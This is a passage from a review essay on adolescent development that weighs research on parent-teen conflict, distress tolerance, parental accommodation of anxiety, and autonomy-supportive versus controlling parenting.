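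The theory that young people learn from negotiation goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Friends cannot simply give each other orders, so each has to state a position, defend it and consider its flaws. Laursen and Hafen stress that, on this view, young people benefit from the reasoning that a disagreement requires, not from the disagreement itself. They cite a study by Kruger in which children's thinking advanced more after conflict with peers than with parents. Most of the difference came from how often children had to elaborate and justify what they said. A parent who argues by giving reasons may therefore offer much the same practice as a friend.

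Adolescents also learn bad habits from coercive conflict. If a boy shouts until his mother stops asking him to do the dishes, he learns that shouting works, and she learns that giving in brings quiet. Their next dispute is likely to reach shouting sooner. Researchers in Oregon developed this idea, known as the coercion model, by observing parents and children together. *Epidemiological research on parent–child conflict in the United States* describes it as an influential explanation of how harsh and ineffective parenting can contribute to antisocial behaviour. Long-term studies are consistent with this kind of escalation. Laursen and Collins report that teenagers' negative feelings towards their parents predicted an increase in the parents' negative feelings towards them a year later, and vice versa. Mutual hostility in early adolescence also predicted how much negative feeling young people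 expressed towards a romantic partner at 18. Laursen and Hafen know of no evidence that coercive conflict has any benefits.

Disengagement is harder to judge. Walking away leaves the problem unsolved, but it can also stop an argument before someone says something unforgivable, and teenagers do it more as they mature. *Chinese adolescents' coping tactics in a parent-adolescent conflict* found that teenagers who were more conciliatory with their parents were more satisfied with life (correlations of 0.35 and 0.37 for the two parents), while those who avoided the conflict were less satisfied (−0.22 and −0.26). Bringing in a third party was almost unrelated to satisfaction (−0.07). Contented teenagers may find it easier to be conciliatory, so these figures don't show which tactic is best.

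Reviewers disagree about how often parents and teenagers compromise. Laursen and Collins, drawing on a small meta-analysis, say that most disputes end when one side submits or disengages and that compromise is relatively rare. Branje and colleagues cite later work in which disputes usually ended in a compromise or an outright win, and rarely in a standoff. Both reviews agree that power plays a large part in these disputes. Neither a teenager nor her mother can easily leave the relationship, so each can be unpleasant without ending it.

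*Parent-adolescent conflict*, a study of Vietnamese teenagers, explains that adolescents learn that friendships can break, so they handle disagreements with friends more carefully. This makes friendship a promising place to practise negotiation. Laursen and Hafen suggest that people may find it easier to apply what they learn from a quarrel to a new friendship or a marriage than to repair damaged relations at home.

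### Renegotiating authority and seeing the other side

A girl may see the state of her bedroom as her own business, while her mother sees it as a matter of hygiene or respect for the household. The developmental psychologist Judith Smetana has studied such differences. According to Laursen and Collins's summary of her research, adolescents come to see more and more matters as personal, while parents still see them as questions of safety or social convention, over which parents have authority.

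Parents and teenagers also differ over how soon teenagers should become independent. In *Conflict processes and transitions in parent and peer relationships*, Collins, Laursen and colleagues asked mothers and their children aged 10 to 17 when they expected young people to start doing each of 47 adultlike things. Branje and colleagues cite this research as evidence that adolescents want to gain autonomy faster than their parents want them to.

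Conflict could gradually close the gap between what parents expect and how their children behave. Suppose a fourteen-year-old comes home at ten when her father expected her at nine. They argue, and he realises that he made the rule for a twelve-year-old. She learns that he minds less about the hour than about not knowing where she is. They agree that she can stay out until ten if she texts him, and he slightly revises his idea of what she can manage. Collins has proposed that parents revise their expectations in this way when a child's behaviour no longer fits them. Branje (2018) likewise treats the exchanges within a conflict as a way for parents and adolescents to move towards a more equal relationship.

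Researchers who watched families solve problems together saw the balance of power shift during puberty. Laursen and Collins report that fathers interrupted their children most around the middle of puberty, and that mothers and teenagers interrupted each other most in mid-adolescence. Later in puberty, mothers interrupted less. By then sons seemed to have more influence on family decisions than their mothers did, and daughters seemed to have about as much as their mothers. This fits the theory, but the balance might have shifted as the children got older even without any quarrels.

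Parents' and teenagers' accounts of their conflicts also grow more alike by late adolescence. According to both reviews, this suggests that arguing helps families align their expectations. But the accounts could equally grow more alike because there are fewer arguments to disagree about.

Conflict might also train perspective-taking, or working out how a situation looks to someone else. Laursen and Hafen cite studies in which teenagers who had constructive disagreements with their parents were better at taking another person's role and had higher self-esteem. But negotiation requires perspective-taking, so the skill may be a cause of constructive disagreements rather than a result of them.

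Studies that follow families over time are more informative. In one by Walker and Taylor, described by Laursen and Collins, adolescents' moral reasoning advanced most when their parents had both supported them and challenged their thinking in earlier conversations. In another, teenagers' self-esteem later declined when parents, especially fathers, made it hard for family members to discuss what they wanted. Both results concern how families talk, which overlaps with autonomy support, and neither suggests that more frequent conflict would help.

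### How much conflict, and in what kind of relationship

Adams and Laursen (2007), in *The Correlates of Conflict*, tested whether the amount of conflict matters differently in good and bad relationships. They surveyed 469 people aged 11 to 18 from a culturally diverse community about disagreements with their mothers, fathers and best friends. They then compared the teenagers' school grades and behaviour at low and moderate levels of conflict:

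| Outcome as conflict rises from low to moderate | Better relationships | Poorer relationships |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | Higher | No gain |
| Delinquency | No increase | Higher |
| Withdrawal from other people | No increase | Higher |

Above the average level, more conflict was associated with worse outcomes in both kinds of relationship. Parents who get on well with their daughter therefore have little reason to worry about an ordinary number of arguments, but the study gives them no reason to argue more.

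The benefit is also narrow. In good relationships, moderate conflict went with better grades, but for delinquency and withdrawal the good relationship only seemed to prevent harm. Grades are an odd measure of what someone learns from a quarrel, and Adams and Laursen's results don't show that the teenagers became better at handling disagreements. Some teenagers who report no conflict get on well with their parents, while others may barely speak to them or may not dare to object.

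Laursen and Hafen build on these results with a set of hypothesized curves. They expect the benefits of constructive conflicts to rise quickly with the first few and then level off, and they expect coercive conflicts to do harm from the first. They admit that they leave out age because so little is known about its role.

They also treat the harms and benefits of conflict as separate, since the same argument can make a teenager both more anxious and more independent. *Evaluating general parent‐adolescent relations as a context for daily relationship processes* found in daily reports that teenagers were in a worse mood on days when they had more conflict with their parents, and that the link with negative mood was stronger where conflict was generally high. As with spaced practice, a teenager's mood that evening is a poor guide to whether she has learned anything. But experiments support the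 use of spaced practice, whereas a bad mood after a quarrel is not evidence that the quarrel was useful.

### Holding one's ground and keeping one's friends

Teenagers need to be able to say no to their friends without losing them. In *The Adolescent Relational Dialectic and the Peer Roots of Adult Social Functioning*, Allen, Chango and Szwedo (2014) followed 184 adolescents from age 13 to 23 and also gathered information from their parents, peers and romantic partners. Teenagers who were less swayed by their peers were better at staying out of trouble over the following decade, but they had more difficulty forming strong friendships as adults.

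Teenagers who managed to keep both their independence and their friends were rated the most competent overall by their parents at age 23. This finding comes from *Teens' Struggles with Peers Forecast Long-Term Adult Problems*, the Society for Research in Child Development's summary of the study. Joseph Allen, who led the research, says a core task of social development is learning to stand up for oneself in ways that preserve and deepen relationships. The parents may, however, have been judging how pleasant their children were to deal with.

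Resisting peer influence differs somewhat from handling a disagreement. Chango, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *Early Adolescent Peer Foundations of Late Adolescent and Young Adult Psychological Adjustment*, came closer to studying disagreement by observing 184 teenagers with their friends. Those who could not establish both autonomy and closeness at 13 had more difficulties later. The study measured their competence in friendships at 18 and their depressive symptoms and withdrawal at 21.

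*Pathways from adolescent close friendship struggles to adult negative affectivity*, by Allen, Costello and colleagues, has the longest follow-up of the three studies, with 169 people assessed repeatedly from age 13 to 32. Those who had struggled to form and keep close friendships in adolescence were more prone to negative emotions at 27 to 32, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier depression, anxiety and behaviour problems. That adjustment makes it less likely that the result only reflects unhappy teenagers becoming unhappy adults. But all three studies come from Allen's research group and their samples probably overlap, so they aren't independent confirmations.

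### Does the conflict do the teaching?

The most serious evidence against a benign view of conflict comes from a larger body of studies on conflict with parents and adolescents' problems, which Weymouth, Buehler and colleagues (2016) pooled in *A Meta‐Analysis of Parent–Adolescent Conflict*. Plain disagreement and hostility were each associated with more problems, and the strength of the association did not depend on which of the two a study had measured.

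This can be reconciled with Adams and Laursen. If moderate conflict is harmless in good relationships but harmful in poor ones, and a lot of conflict is harmful in both, the average effect across all families would still be negative. The favourable cases would then be exceptions to a generally unfavourable pattern. Weymouth and colleagues conclude that disagreement has negative effects on young people, a stronger claim than studies of this kind can support.

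Problems can also cause conflict. *Associations between Adolescents' Interpersonal Relationships, School Well-being, and Academic Achievement* followed students from sixth to seventh grade. Those who were more stressed by school in sixth grade had more conflict a year later with parents (a standardised effect of 0.15), friends (0.19) and teachers (0.25). Over the same year, conflict with teachers predicted later school stress much more weakly (0.08). Tired and worried students may pick fights, and in a survey taken at one moment, those fights could easily look like the cause of the worry.

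The same problem affects the favourable findings. An articulate and even-tempered girl is likely to argue constructively, keep her friends and do well at school, whether or not the arguments taught her anything. She may also have inherited her temperament from parents who argue the same way. The quality of a relationship is also hard to separate from the amount of conflict in it. In *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features in Self- and Other-Perceptions*, adolescents who felt more positive about their relationship with their parents also reported fewer conflicts with them.

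Laursen and Collins describe a long dispute over how much parents influence their children. They note that both sides agree that little more can be learned from surveys that measure parents' behaviour and children's outcomes at the same time. Adams and Laursen's study is a survey of that kind. Laursen is also an author of both meta-analyses of how conflict changes with age and of several of the reviews cited here, so the favourable account of moderate conflict rests largely on one researcher's work.

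### Teaching teenagers to resolve conflict

It would be unethical to assign teenagers to years of quarrelling, but schools can teach some students to handle quarrels better and compare them with others. These programmes usually cover negotiation or peer mediation, in which trained students help others settle a dispute. Students and teachers at Hatch End High School in Harrow, London, helped start a review of this research by choosing relationships as its subject. They wanted to know how schools could improve young people's relationships with one another, their teachers and their families.

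The resulting review, the EPPI Centre's *Conflict resolution and peer mediation*, found some benefits for pupils, although the programmes varied a good deal. A later summary, the EPPI Centre's *Conflict resolution*, adds that pupils retained knowledge and skills after the programmes ended, with some lasting effects on behaviour and discipline. Few studies reported negative results. One of the larger evaluations, Students for Peace, covered eight schools. That is a small number for judging a whole-school programme, because a new head teacher at one school could change the results.

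These studies are better evidence that conflict skills can be taught than that teenagers learn them from ordinary conflict. A student in a mediation course hears what to do, practises it and gets comments from an adult, much as Kapur's students had a lesson after their attempts. A teenager arguing about a curfew gets the practice without the instruction. The trials also provide little evidence about what happens at home. Jones, in *Conflict Resolution Education*, notes that supporters promote such programmes as a way to make schools safe and drug-free, and a school can have fewer fights while its students continue to fight with their parents.

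## How do young people learn to bear distress, and when does relief get in the way?

After a row about her curfew, a fifteen-year-old may feel angry and a little ashamed. If she leaves the feeling alone, most of it may be gone by breakfast. Or she can ask her father every ten minutes whether he is still cross, and feel better each time he says no. Leaving the feeling alone takes distress tolerance, the ability to bear unpleasant feelings without immediately escaping them. In *Distress Tolerance and Psychopathological Symptoms and Disorders*, a review of research on adults, Leyro, Zvolensky and Bernstein (2010) found links between distress tolerance and various psychological symptoms and disorders. They also found that researchers defined and measured distress tolerance in very different ways.

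### Asking people, or making them uncomfortable

People who fill in the Distress Tolerance Scale, a common questionnaire, rate how far they agree with 15 statements. *Association between personality traits and symptoms of depression and anxiety* quotes one of them: "Feeling distressed or upset is unbearable to me." Others concern whether the person accepts such feelings, whether the feelings absorb their attention, and what they would do to stop the feelings.

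Other researchers make people uncomfortable and time how long they put up with it. In *Historical Perspectives, Theory, and Measurement of Distress Tolerance*, Zvolensky, Leyro and colleagues (2011) describe tests in which people hold a hand in ice water, or trace a star they can see only in a mirror while an irritating tone sounds at every slip. They can stop whenever they like. Zvolensky and colleagues distinguish distress tolerance from persistence, which usually means keeping at a task to earn something. The tests don't separate the two cleanly, because in several of them people can earn a reward by doing well.

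*Time Doesn't Change Everything* (Cummings, Bornovalova and colleagues, 2013) describes a children's computer game about a caged bird. A green dot jumps between ten numbered boxes. If a child clicks the right box before the dot moves, the child earns a point and the bird flies out with a chirp. Otherwise, a loud, unpleasant noise plays and the bird stays in its cage. The program first adjusts the speed to the child's skill and then halves the time allowed, so that good players struggle too. The last round runs at this speed for up to five minutes. Children can quit at any point, although they know that their prize depends on how well they do. Their score is the number of seconds before they quit.

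If questionnaires and tests measured the same ability, people who said they could bear distress would also last longer on the tests. Glassman, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *A Brief Report on the Assessment of Distress Tolerance*, gave 83 undergraduates two questionnaires and two tests. In the table, 1 means that two measures ranked the students identically, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

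| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire on emotional distress, questionnaire on physical discomfort | 0.31 |
| Questionnaire on emotional distress, mirror tracing | 0.05 |
| Questionnaire on emotional distress, breath-holding | 0.09 |
| Questionnaire on physical discomfort, mirror tracing | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on physical discomfort, breath-holding | 0.14 |
| Mirror tracing, breath-holding | 0.12 |

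Only the first of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. With 83 students, the study could have missed a weak link, but not a strong one. Hsu, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the structure of distress tolerance*, studied a larger sample of 288 students, but their results did not fit a single ability, or even two related abilities, one measured by questionnaires and one by tests.

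People may not know how they will behave when upset, or may prefer to give a flattering answer. In *Validation and Clinical Correlates of the Behavioral Indicator of Resiliency to Distress Task*, Tonarely, Hirlemann and colleagues (2020) gave the bird game to 348 patients aged 10 to 18 with emotional disorders. They concluded that a questionnaire measures how well young people think they can handle bad feelings, while the game measures whether they keep going when frustrated. According to their parents, those who quit early were more anxious about school and separation.

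The tests also have a problem, because students can persist for reasons other than tolerance of frustration. One of Glassman's students gave up on the mirror tracing after 29 seconds, and another kept at it for 27 minutes. The second student may have been good at bearing frustration, but she may also have liked puzzles or wanted the money, since the researchers had said that payment depended on how far she got.

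### Does it grow during adolescence?

Cummings and colleagues had 277 children from the Washington, D.C. area play the bird game once a year for four years. The children were 11 on average at the start and 14 at the end. They lasted an average of 215 seconds in the first year and 211 in the fourth. Executive functions improve steeply over the same years, so if the game measures a real ability, that ability does not seem to strengthen automatically with age. But the game ends after 300 seconds, which leaves the best players no room to improve. Playing also upset the children only mildly (their bad feelings rose by 0.15 to 0.28 SD), so the game may reveal little about how teenagers cope with something like a breakup.

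Cummings and colleagues describe distress tolerance as stable, but the average was more stable than individual children's scores. Scores in the first and fourth years correlated at only 0.24 for one sex and 0.30 for the other, and 38% of the children moved up or down by more than one standard deviation over that time. Either children change a good deal at this age, or the game used to test them measures distress tolerance poorly.

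In the first year, children who quit sooner had more symptoms of anxiety, especially the girls. But quitting early did not predict whether anxiety or depression would get worse over the next three years. Cummings and colleagues infer that poor tolerance of distress and anxiety probably both come from a broader trait, such as a tendency towards negative emotion.

Children who lasted longer became more defiant as they got older. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a teenager who can bear a lot of distress may also keep fighting with her parents when she would do better to stop. They also report that high tolerance predicted a fall in symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. This is doubtful because the coefficient is positive (0.38), which would normally mean that symptoms fell less in these children.

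Other studies of young people are no more conclusive. *Distress tolerance and early adolescent externalizing and internalizing symptoms* (Daughters, Reynolds and colleagues, 2009) compared children at a single point in time. Low tolerance was associated with alcohol use among white children, delinquent behaviour among Black children, and anxiety and depression among girls. A link found in only one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one that holds for everybody. *Distress tolerance interacts with negative life events to predict depressive symptoms across adolescence* (Felton, Collado and colleagues, 2019) followed 117 teenagers from about the age of 16. The strength of the link between bad events and growing depressive symptoms depended on the teenagers' distress tolerance. This is consistent with the idea that tolerance matters mainly when teenagers face distressing events,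 but the sample was small.

### How relief keeps a fear going

Clinicians are less interested in how many seconds a child lasts than in what she learns by leaving. Negative reinforcement means that people repeat an action because it removed something unpleasant. ("Negative" refers to the removal, and has nothing to do with punishment.)

Suppose a fourteen-year-old has to give a talk in class on Thursday. On Wednesday night his heart is pounding, and he asks his mother to tell the school that he is ill. She agrees, and within a minute he feels better. Because the relief came so soon after he asked, he is likely to ask again before the next talk, and probably sooner.

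He also misses the chance to find out that he was wrong. He expected the class to laugh and his fear to keep rising until he couldn't stand it. If he had given the talk, he might have seen that most of the class was barely paying attention and that his heart slowed down after the second slide. Because he stayed home, he still believes both predictions. By the next talk, his classmates have also had one more practice than he has, which gives him slightly more reason to be afraid.

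According to *Cognitive control*, an article on mental health, people who cannot withstand bad feelings may never get used to them, and they miss the chance to gain confidence in managing them. Avoidance then makes the problem worse, and so can "safety aids", props that make a frightening situation feel safe. If the boy does give his talk but reads every word from his phone, he may credit the phone rather than himself. Zvolensky and colleagues make a similar argument about people who flee the bodily sensations of fear, though they present it as theory.

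Asking for reassurance can work the same way. Someone who asks "Will I be all right?" feels better when the answer is yes, but nobody can be certain about the future, so the doubt returns and they ask again. Arjun Sharda, the 15-year-old from Texas who kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be ruined, may have been doing this on a small scale the evening before a chemistry test, though one nervous evening doesn't mean he has a disorder.

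This account applies only when the fear is exaggerated. A girl also feels relief when she avoids a boy who has threatened her, but she has no false prediction to correct.

### Accommodation, and the trial that treated only parents

Parents often help young people escape distress. Clinicians call the changes that other people make to spare an anxious young person distress "accommodation". A father might drive his daughter to school because the bus frightens her, order for her in restaurants, and answer twenty texts a day asking whether he is safe. Each time, her fear drops and he no longer has to see her frightened, so both have a reason to do the same again, as in coercive quarrels.

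Anxious children tend to have accommodating parents, but that alone does not show that accommodation keeps children anxious, because parents also make more allowances for a frightened child. A better test is to change what the parents do, without treating the children, and see whether the children improve.

Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) is a treatment of this kind. According to *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, SPACE works only on the family's accommodation, and therapists do not treat the child. Parents learn to recognise how they accommodate, to do less of it, and to cope with the child's reaction. The father might tell his daughter that from Monday he will answer only one text a day, and plan what to do when she sends a second.

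In 2020 Eli Lebowitz and colleagues compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard treatment, in which a therapist helps the child question anxious thoughts and gradually face feared situations. *Mindful Parenting Group Intervention for Parents of Children with Anxiety Disorders* reports that, in this comparison, reducing accommodation lowered children's anxiety as much as treating the children themselves.

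This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by no more than a small margin set in advance. In a hypothetical trial where CBT lowered an anxiety score by 10 points and the margin was 3, the new treatment would pass only if the data ruled out an average improvement of less than 7. Such a trial relies on earlier evidence that the established treatment works, because comparing two treatments cannot show how many children would have improved with neither. CBT has that evidence, although up to 40% of anxious children improve very little with it.

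The result is the best evidence here that taking away a way to escape distress helps, because the therapists changed only what the parents did. It doesn't prove that reducing accommodation caused the improvement. In *Tele-SPACE*, a study of 50 mothers who took the programme in groups by video, mothers accommodated less afterwards and their children were less anxious, but the mothers' own anxiety and depression had also fallen, which may have helped the children in other ways. The study also had no comparison group, so some of these families might have improved anyway. The children were 11 on average, and sixteen-year-olds have more ways of finding relief that their parents don't control.

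Children whose parents join their CBT do no better in the short term than children who have CBT alone. What parents do at home seems to matter more than whether they attend sessions.

### Teaching teenagers to read stress differently

SPACE removes some of the help that makes a fear go away. Another approach leaves the stressful situation as it is and changes how a teenager interprets the feeling. David Yeager, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and his colleagues developed a lesson that takes this approach and reported the results in *A synergistic mindsets intervention protects adolescents from stress* (2022).

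Students complete the lesson online by themselves in about 30 minutes. *When do the effects of single‐session interventions persist?* describes the two ideas it combines. One is that people can develop their abilities by taking on hard things, so a difficult assignment is a chance to improve. The other is that the body's stress response can help. A racing heart, for example, sends more oxygenated blood to the brain. A student who believes both ideas has less reason to put off a hard chemistry problem when it makes her heart race. Putting it off would bring relief that evening but leave her further behind the next day.

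When a student's heart is racing before a test, an explanation of why will still apply next month, when nobody is there to give it, whereas simple reassurance that she'll be fine would need repeating before the next test.

In an earlier version of the work, *A Synergistic Mindsets Intervention Protects Adolescents from Social Stress* (2021), Yeager and colleagues noted that most programmes to improve teenagers' responses to stress had either failed in rigorous evaluations or been hard to offer widely. They found that their own lesson improved those responses, and the improvement replicated, which makes it more credible than a single success would. Replication doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, however. Later researchers have run a longitudinal randomised trial to test whether it lasts when the people around the student support the same ideas.

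As with the peer mediation courses, this is evidence that adults can teach the skill, not that teenagers learn it from stress alone.

### Comfort, adversity and toughening

Comforting children can help them learn to bear distress. Babies can't calm themselves, so a parent rocks them, feeds them and speaks softly, and over the years the child does more of the calming herself. This comfort resembles scaffolding. It becomes accommodation when the parent removes the distressing situation instead of helping the child through it. A father comforts his frightened daughter when he waits with her at the bus stop, says he can see she is scared and tells her he thinks she can manage. Driving her to school instead would be accommodation.

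There is also plenty of distress that young people shouldn't be expected to learn from. *Distress Tolerance as a Mechanism Linking Violence Exposure to Problematic Alcohol use* reports on 287 adolescents aged 16 and 17. Those exposed to more violence gave up sooner on a frustrating arithmetic test (a standardised effect of −0.21), the opposite of what we would expect if suffering built tolerance by itself.

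The wider evidence is mixed and depends on the measure. According to *Childhood bullying victimization, emotion regulation, rumination, distress tolerance, and depressive symptoms*, earlier research linked physical abuse and emotional neglect in childhood to higher tolerance on questionnaires, but linked emotional abuse and family violence to quitting unpleasant tasks sooner. People who have been through a great deal may report high tolerance because they believe they can bear anything, even if they can't.

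The best-known evidence that some hardship helps comes from Seery, Holman and Silver (2010), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*. They asked 2,398 American adults whether and how often they had experienced each of 37 bad events, including serious illness, assault, bereavement, divorce and natural disaster, and then tracked their mental health for several years. People who had experienced some adversity reported less distress, fewer difficulties in daily life, fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more satisfaction with life than people who had experienced either a great deal or none. People with some past adversity were also the least affected when something bad happened during the study.

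Seery and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Richard Dienstbier's theory of toughening, which holds that limited stress followed by time to recover makes people more likely to see the next difficulty as manageable. People under constant stress have no chance to recover, and those sheltered from all stress get no practice in coping with it. Seery and colleagues compare stress to exercise, which builds fitness in moderation but causes injury in excess.

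The study cannot show that the adversity caused the resilience, because people were not randomly assigned to experience it. Those with no bad events may have differed in other ways. Many events on the list happened to people they loved, so having few close relationships would leave someone with fewer events to report, and might also make them less happy. People may also forget events that they got over easily. And a death in the family is very different from a failed test or a lonely weekend, so the results are little help in judging how much everyday frustration a fourteen-year-old needs.

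Experiments with monkeys come closer to showing a cause. Young monkeys exposed to occasional stress later coped better with new stressors than monkeys that were not. In another experiment, infant monkeys that could control when they got food and water grew up less fearful and more curious than those that could not. That result suggests that being able to affect their situation matters for young animals, and this ability also distinguishes productive struggle from mere hardship.

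The closest evidence on teenagers that Seery and colleagues cite is a study of jobs by Mortimer and Staff. In that study, young adults under stress at work tended to have lower self-esteem and more depressed moods, unless they had already dealt with work stress as adolescents. But teenagers who take and keep demanding jobs may have been hardier to begin with.

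## When does help from adults build independence, and when does it replace it?

Parents in the SPACE programme give their anxious children less help so that the children learn to manage fear. In other situations, teenagers need more help. A fifteen-year-old choosing her school subjects for the next two years needs information she doesn't have, and a parent who says nothing to make her independent may only leave her guessing. In self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the amount of help matters less than whether the teenager still acts for reasons of her own.

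### Autonomy is not doing without help

The theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. *A Systematic Review of “Helicopter Parenting”* describes them as autonomy (feeling free to make one's own choices), competence (feeling confident in one's abilities) and relatedness (having caring relationships). Satisfying one need does not make up for lacking another.

In this theory, the opposite of autonomy is being controlled, not being dependent. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can autonomously rely on others or defer to an authority they trust. Conversely, if a boy's parents are tired of discussing his school subjects and tell him to sort it out alone, he is independent, but not by choice.

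The theory also distinguishes between reasons for doing the same work. A student might keep taking chemistry because she enjoys it, or because she wants to be a vet and will need it. Both reasons count as autonomous motivation. She might also keep taking it because she would feel guilty about disappointing her mother, which psychologists call introjected motivation, or because her mother would otherwise take away her phone. Her homework may look the same in all four cases, but the theory predicts that autonomous motivation will hold up better when nobody is checking.

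### Choosing school subjects

Suppose the girl wants to drop chemistry for drama, although she has talked for years about becoming a vet. An autonomy-supportive father asks what she likes about drama and what has gone wrong in chemistry. He tells her that veterinary courses may require chemistry and suggests she look up two of them. He leaves the decision to her but insists that she hand in the form by Friday, explaining that late students get whatever places are left.

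A controlling father tells her he hasn't worked all these years to watch her waste her talent, and is cold to her until she gives in. Researchers call this psychological control, which includes guilt, threats and withdrawing affection. They distinguish it from firm, fair rules, which Bradshaw and colleagues think can help children learn to regulate themselves. So the Friday deadline is compatible with supporting her autonomy.

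Another father wants to spare his daughter the worry, so he compares the subjects and fills in the form himself. He hasn't pressured her and may have chosen better than she would have, but she has had no practice in choosing. This is overparenting, help or protection beyond what a child of that age needs. A father who says "It's your life" and leaves the room doesn't support his daughter's autonomy either, because he gives her neither information nor his point of view.

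The same differences appear in help with homework. In *Parent Autonomy Support, Academic Achievement, and Psychosocial Functioning*, Vasquez, Patall and colleagues (2015) describe a supportive parent who asks how the child would approach an assignment and encourages the child to work in their own way, and a controlling parent who tells the child exactly how to do it.

### What the pooled studies found

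Vasquez and colleagues combined 36 studies of parents' autonomy support. Bradshaw and colleagues later combined 238 studies, with more than 126,000 participants, on autonomy support and psychological control. The largest review, *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* (2026), covers 404 studies from 53 countries, with young people aged 14 on average. For overparenting, there is a separate meta-analysis, *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health*. Their main results are correlations:

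| Source | Parents' behaviour | Outcome in the child | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez and colleagues | Autonomy support | School achievement | 0.11 |
| Vasquez and colleagues | Autonomy support | Autonomous motivation | 0.19 |
| Vasquez and colleagues | Autonomy support | Feeling competent | 0.21 |
| Vasquez and colleagues | Autonomy support | Self-esteem and well-being | 0.38 |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Autonomy support | Well-being | 0.30 |
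| Bradshaw and colleagues | Psychological control | Depression, anxiety and bad moods | 0.26 |
| *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* | Autonomy support | Anxiety, depression and withdrawal | −0.18 |
| *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* | Autonomy support | Aggression and delinquency | −0.13 |
| *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health* | Overparenting | Depression | 0.20 |
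| *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health* | Overparenting | Anxiety | 0.16 |

The link with achievement is weak. On these figures, a student whose parents are one standard deviation (SD) more supportive than average would score about 0.11 SD above average in achievement, a difference a teacher would hardly notice. When Vasquez and colleagues adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished, the correlation fell to about 0.08. *The role of caregiver sensitivity in children's developmental outcomes* reports that Pinquart's meta-analysis of children with an average age of 13 also found a correlation of 0.11.

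The links with well-being are stronger, and autonomy support seems to be more than the absence of control. Bradshaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between support and well-being even among parents who were equally controlling, and the link was stronger in adolescents than in adults.

The 2026 review also tested the theory's distinction between autonomy and independence. Parents support autonomy by encouraging teenagers to make choices that reflect their own values, with or without help, and independence by encouraging them to think and solve problems without their parents. Support for autonomy had a correlation of −0.22 with anxiety, depression and withdrawal, compared with −0.13 for independence. The correlations with aggression and delinquency were −0.18 for autonomy and −0.07 for independence. These results favour the theory, though not decisively, because parents who encourage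 one usually encourage the other too, and the reviewers could classify only about 60% of the studies.

None of these figures measures how well a teenager later manages alone. A happy sixteen-year-old with good grades may still be unable to choose her own subjects.

### Which came first, the help or the trouble?

Most of these studies measured parents and children at the same time, and the correlations would look much the same if children's difficulties caused all the parental interference. Anxious children lead their parents to accommodate their anxiety, and a teenager who is failing maths or can't get out of bed may also prompt overparenting. Parents find it easier to trust a capable, cheerful teenager with a decision.

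Studies that follow families over time suggest that parents and students influence each other. Xu, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Reciprocal Effects Among Parental Homework Support, Effort, and Achievement?*, surveyed 336 ninth-graders twice. Students whose parents supported their autonomy over homework later did better in maths, while those whose parents helped with the content later worked harder but did worse. Yet students who had worked harder at the start later received more autonomy support. The parents who helped with content may have done so because they noticed a problem that hadn't yet shown up in the student's marks.

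Jang and Suh (2021), in *Longitudinal Effects of Parental Academic Support on Academic Achievement in Korea*, used a nationally representative sample of 6,836 students to compare parents who acted as companions in schoolwork with parents who managed it. Companionship had lasting positive effects on achievement. Management had no effect on achievement or self-regulation after three years, and it increased amotivation, the feeling of having no reason to study. But in simple correlations, both kinds of support were associated with better development. Management looked harmful only in a statistical model that separated it from companionship, and such results can depend on how researchers build the model.

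Parental control doesn't always go with poor results at school. In *The Role of Parenting Styles in Schoolchildren's Homework Motivation*, a study of Russian high-school students, controlling parents tended to have children who did homework out of guilt, and those children persisted more and had higher grades. Parents who judge their methods by grades could reasonably conclude that guilt works, but self-determination theory would predict costs elsewhere, in the student's mood or in what she does after leaving home.

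### Who reports the parenting, and where

In many of these studies, each teenager rates both her parents and her own happiness. A miserable week may lower both ratings. This could explain part of the gap between 0.38 for well-being and 0.11 for achievement, since schools record grades independently.

The results of Bradshaw and colleagues show a worrying sign of this. Psychological control was related to children's distress when children or parents reported the control, but not reliably when outsiders such as trained observers or teachers did. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that outsiders miss subtle forms of control, which is plausible because a father's cold silence may mean nothing to a stranger. But the results would look the same if unhappy teenagers judged their parents more harshly.

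Self-report seems to matter less for achievement. Vasquez and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 in the eight samples where researchers observed the parents and 0.11 in the 18 where children described them. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that children's reports inflate the link with grades.

Critics of self-determination theory have argued that autonomy matters less where families value duty and obedience, and the 2026 review partly supports them. The link between encouraging independence and fewer emotional problems was weaker in countries where people expect and accept unequal power. But the link for encouraging teenagers to act on their own values was similar in both kinds of country. The review also describes a study in which letting adolescents choose independently was associated with better outcomes in the United States but not in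 Ghana. There is little evidence from outside richer regions. Bradshaw and colleagues found fewer than five studies of any of their main questions in Africa, South America or Oceania.

Experiments in which researchers train some parents and not others would settle more than another survey. Vasquez and colleagues found so few of these experiments that they excluded them.

### When an adult takes over

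Researchers can assign children to a few minutes of help more easily than to years of it. Leonard and colleagues (2021) tested brief help with American four- and five-year-olds. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) describes how an adult in these experiments remarked that a task was hard, offered to "just do it for you" and took over. Those children gave up sooner on a later task. They had not asked for help, and the experiments measured their persistence soon afterwards, so the results don't show what happens when parents take over for years.

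Sierksma and Brummelman ran three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged 7 to 9. Each child solved six puzzles on a computer and was told that three answers were right, whatever the real score. The computer then told the child that a researcher had looked at the answers and decided that the child needed the solution to the next puzzle, a hint or no help, but the choice was actually random.

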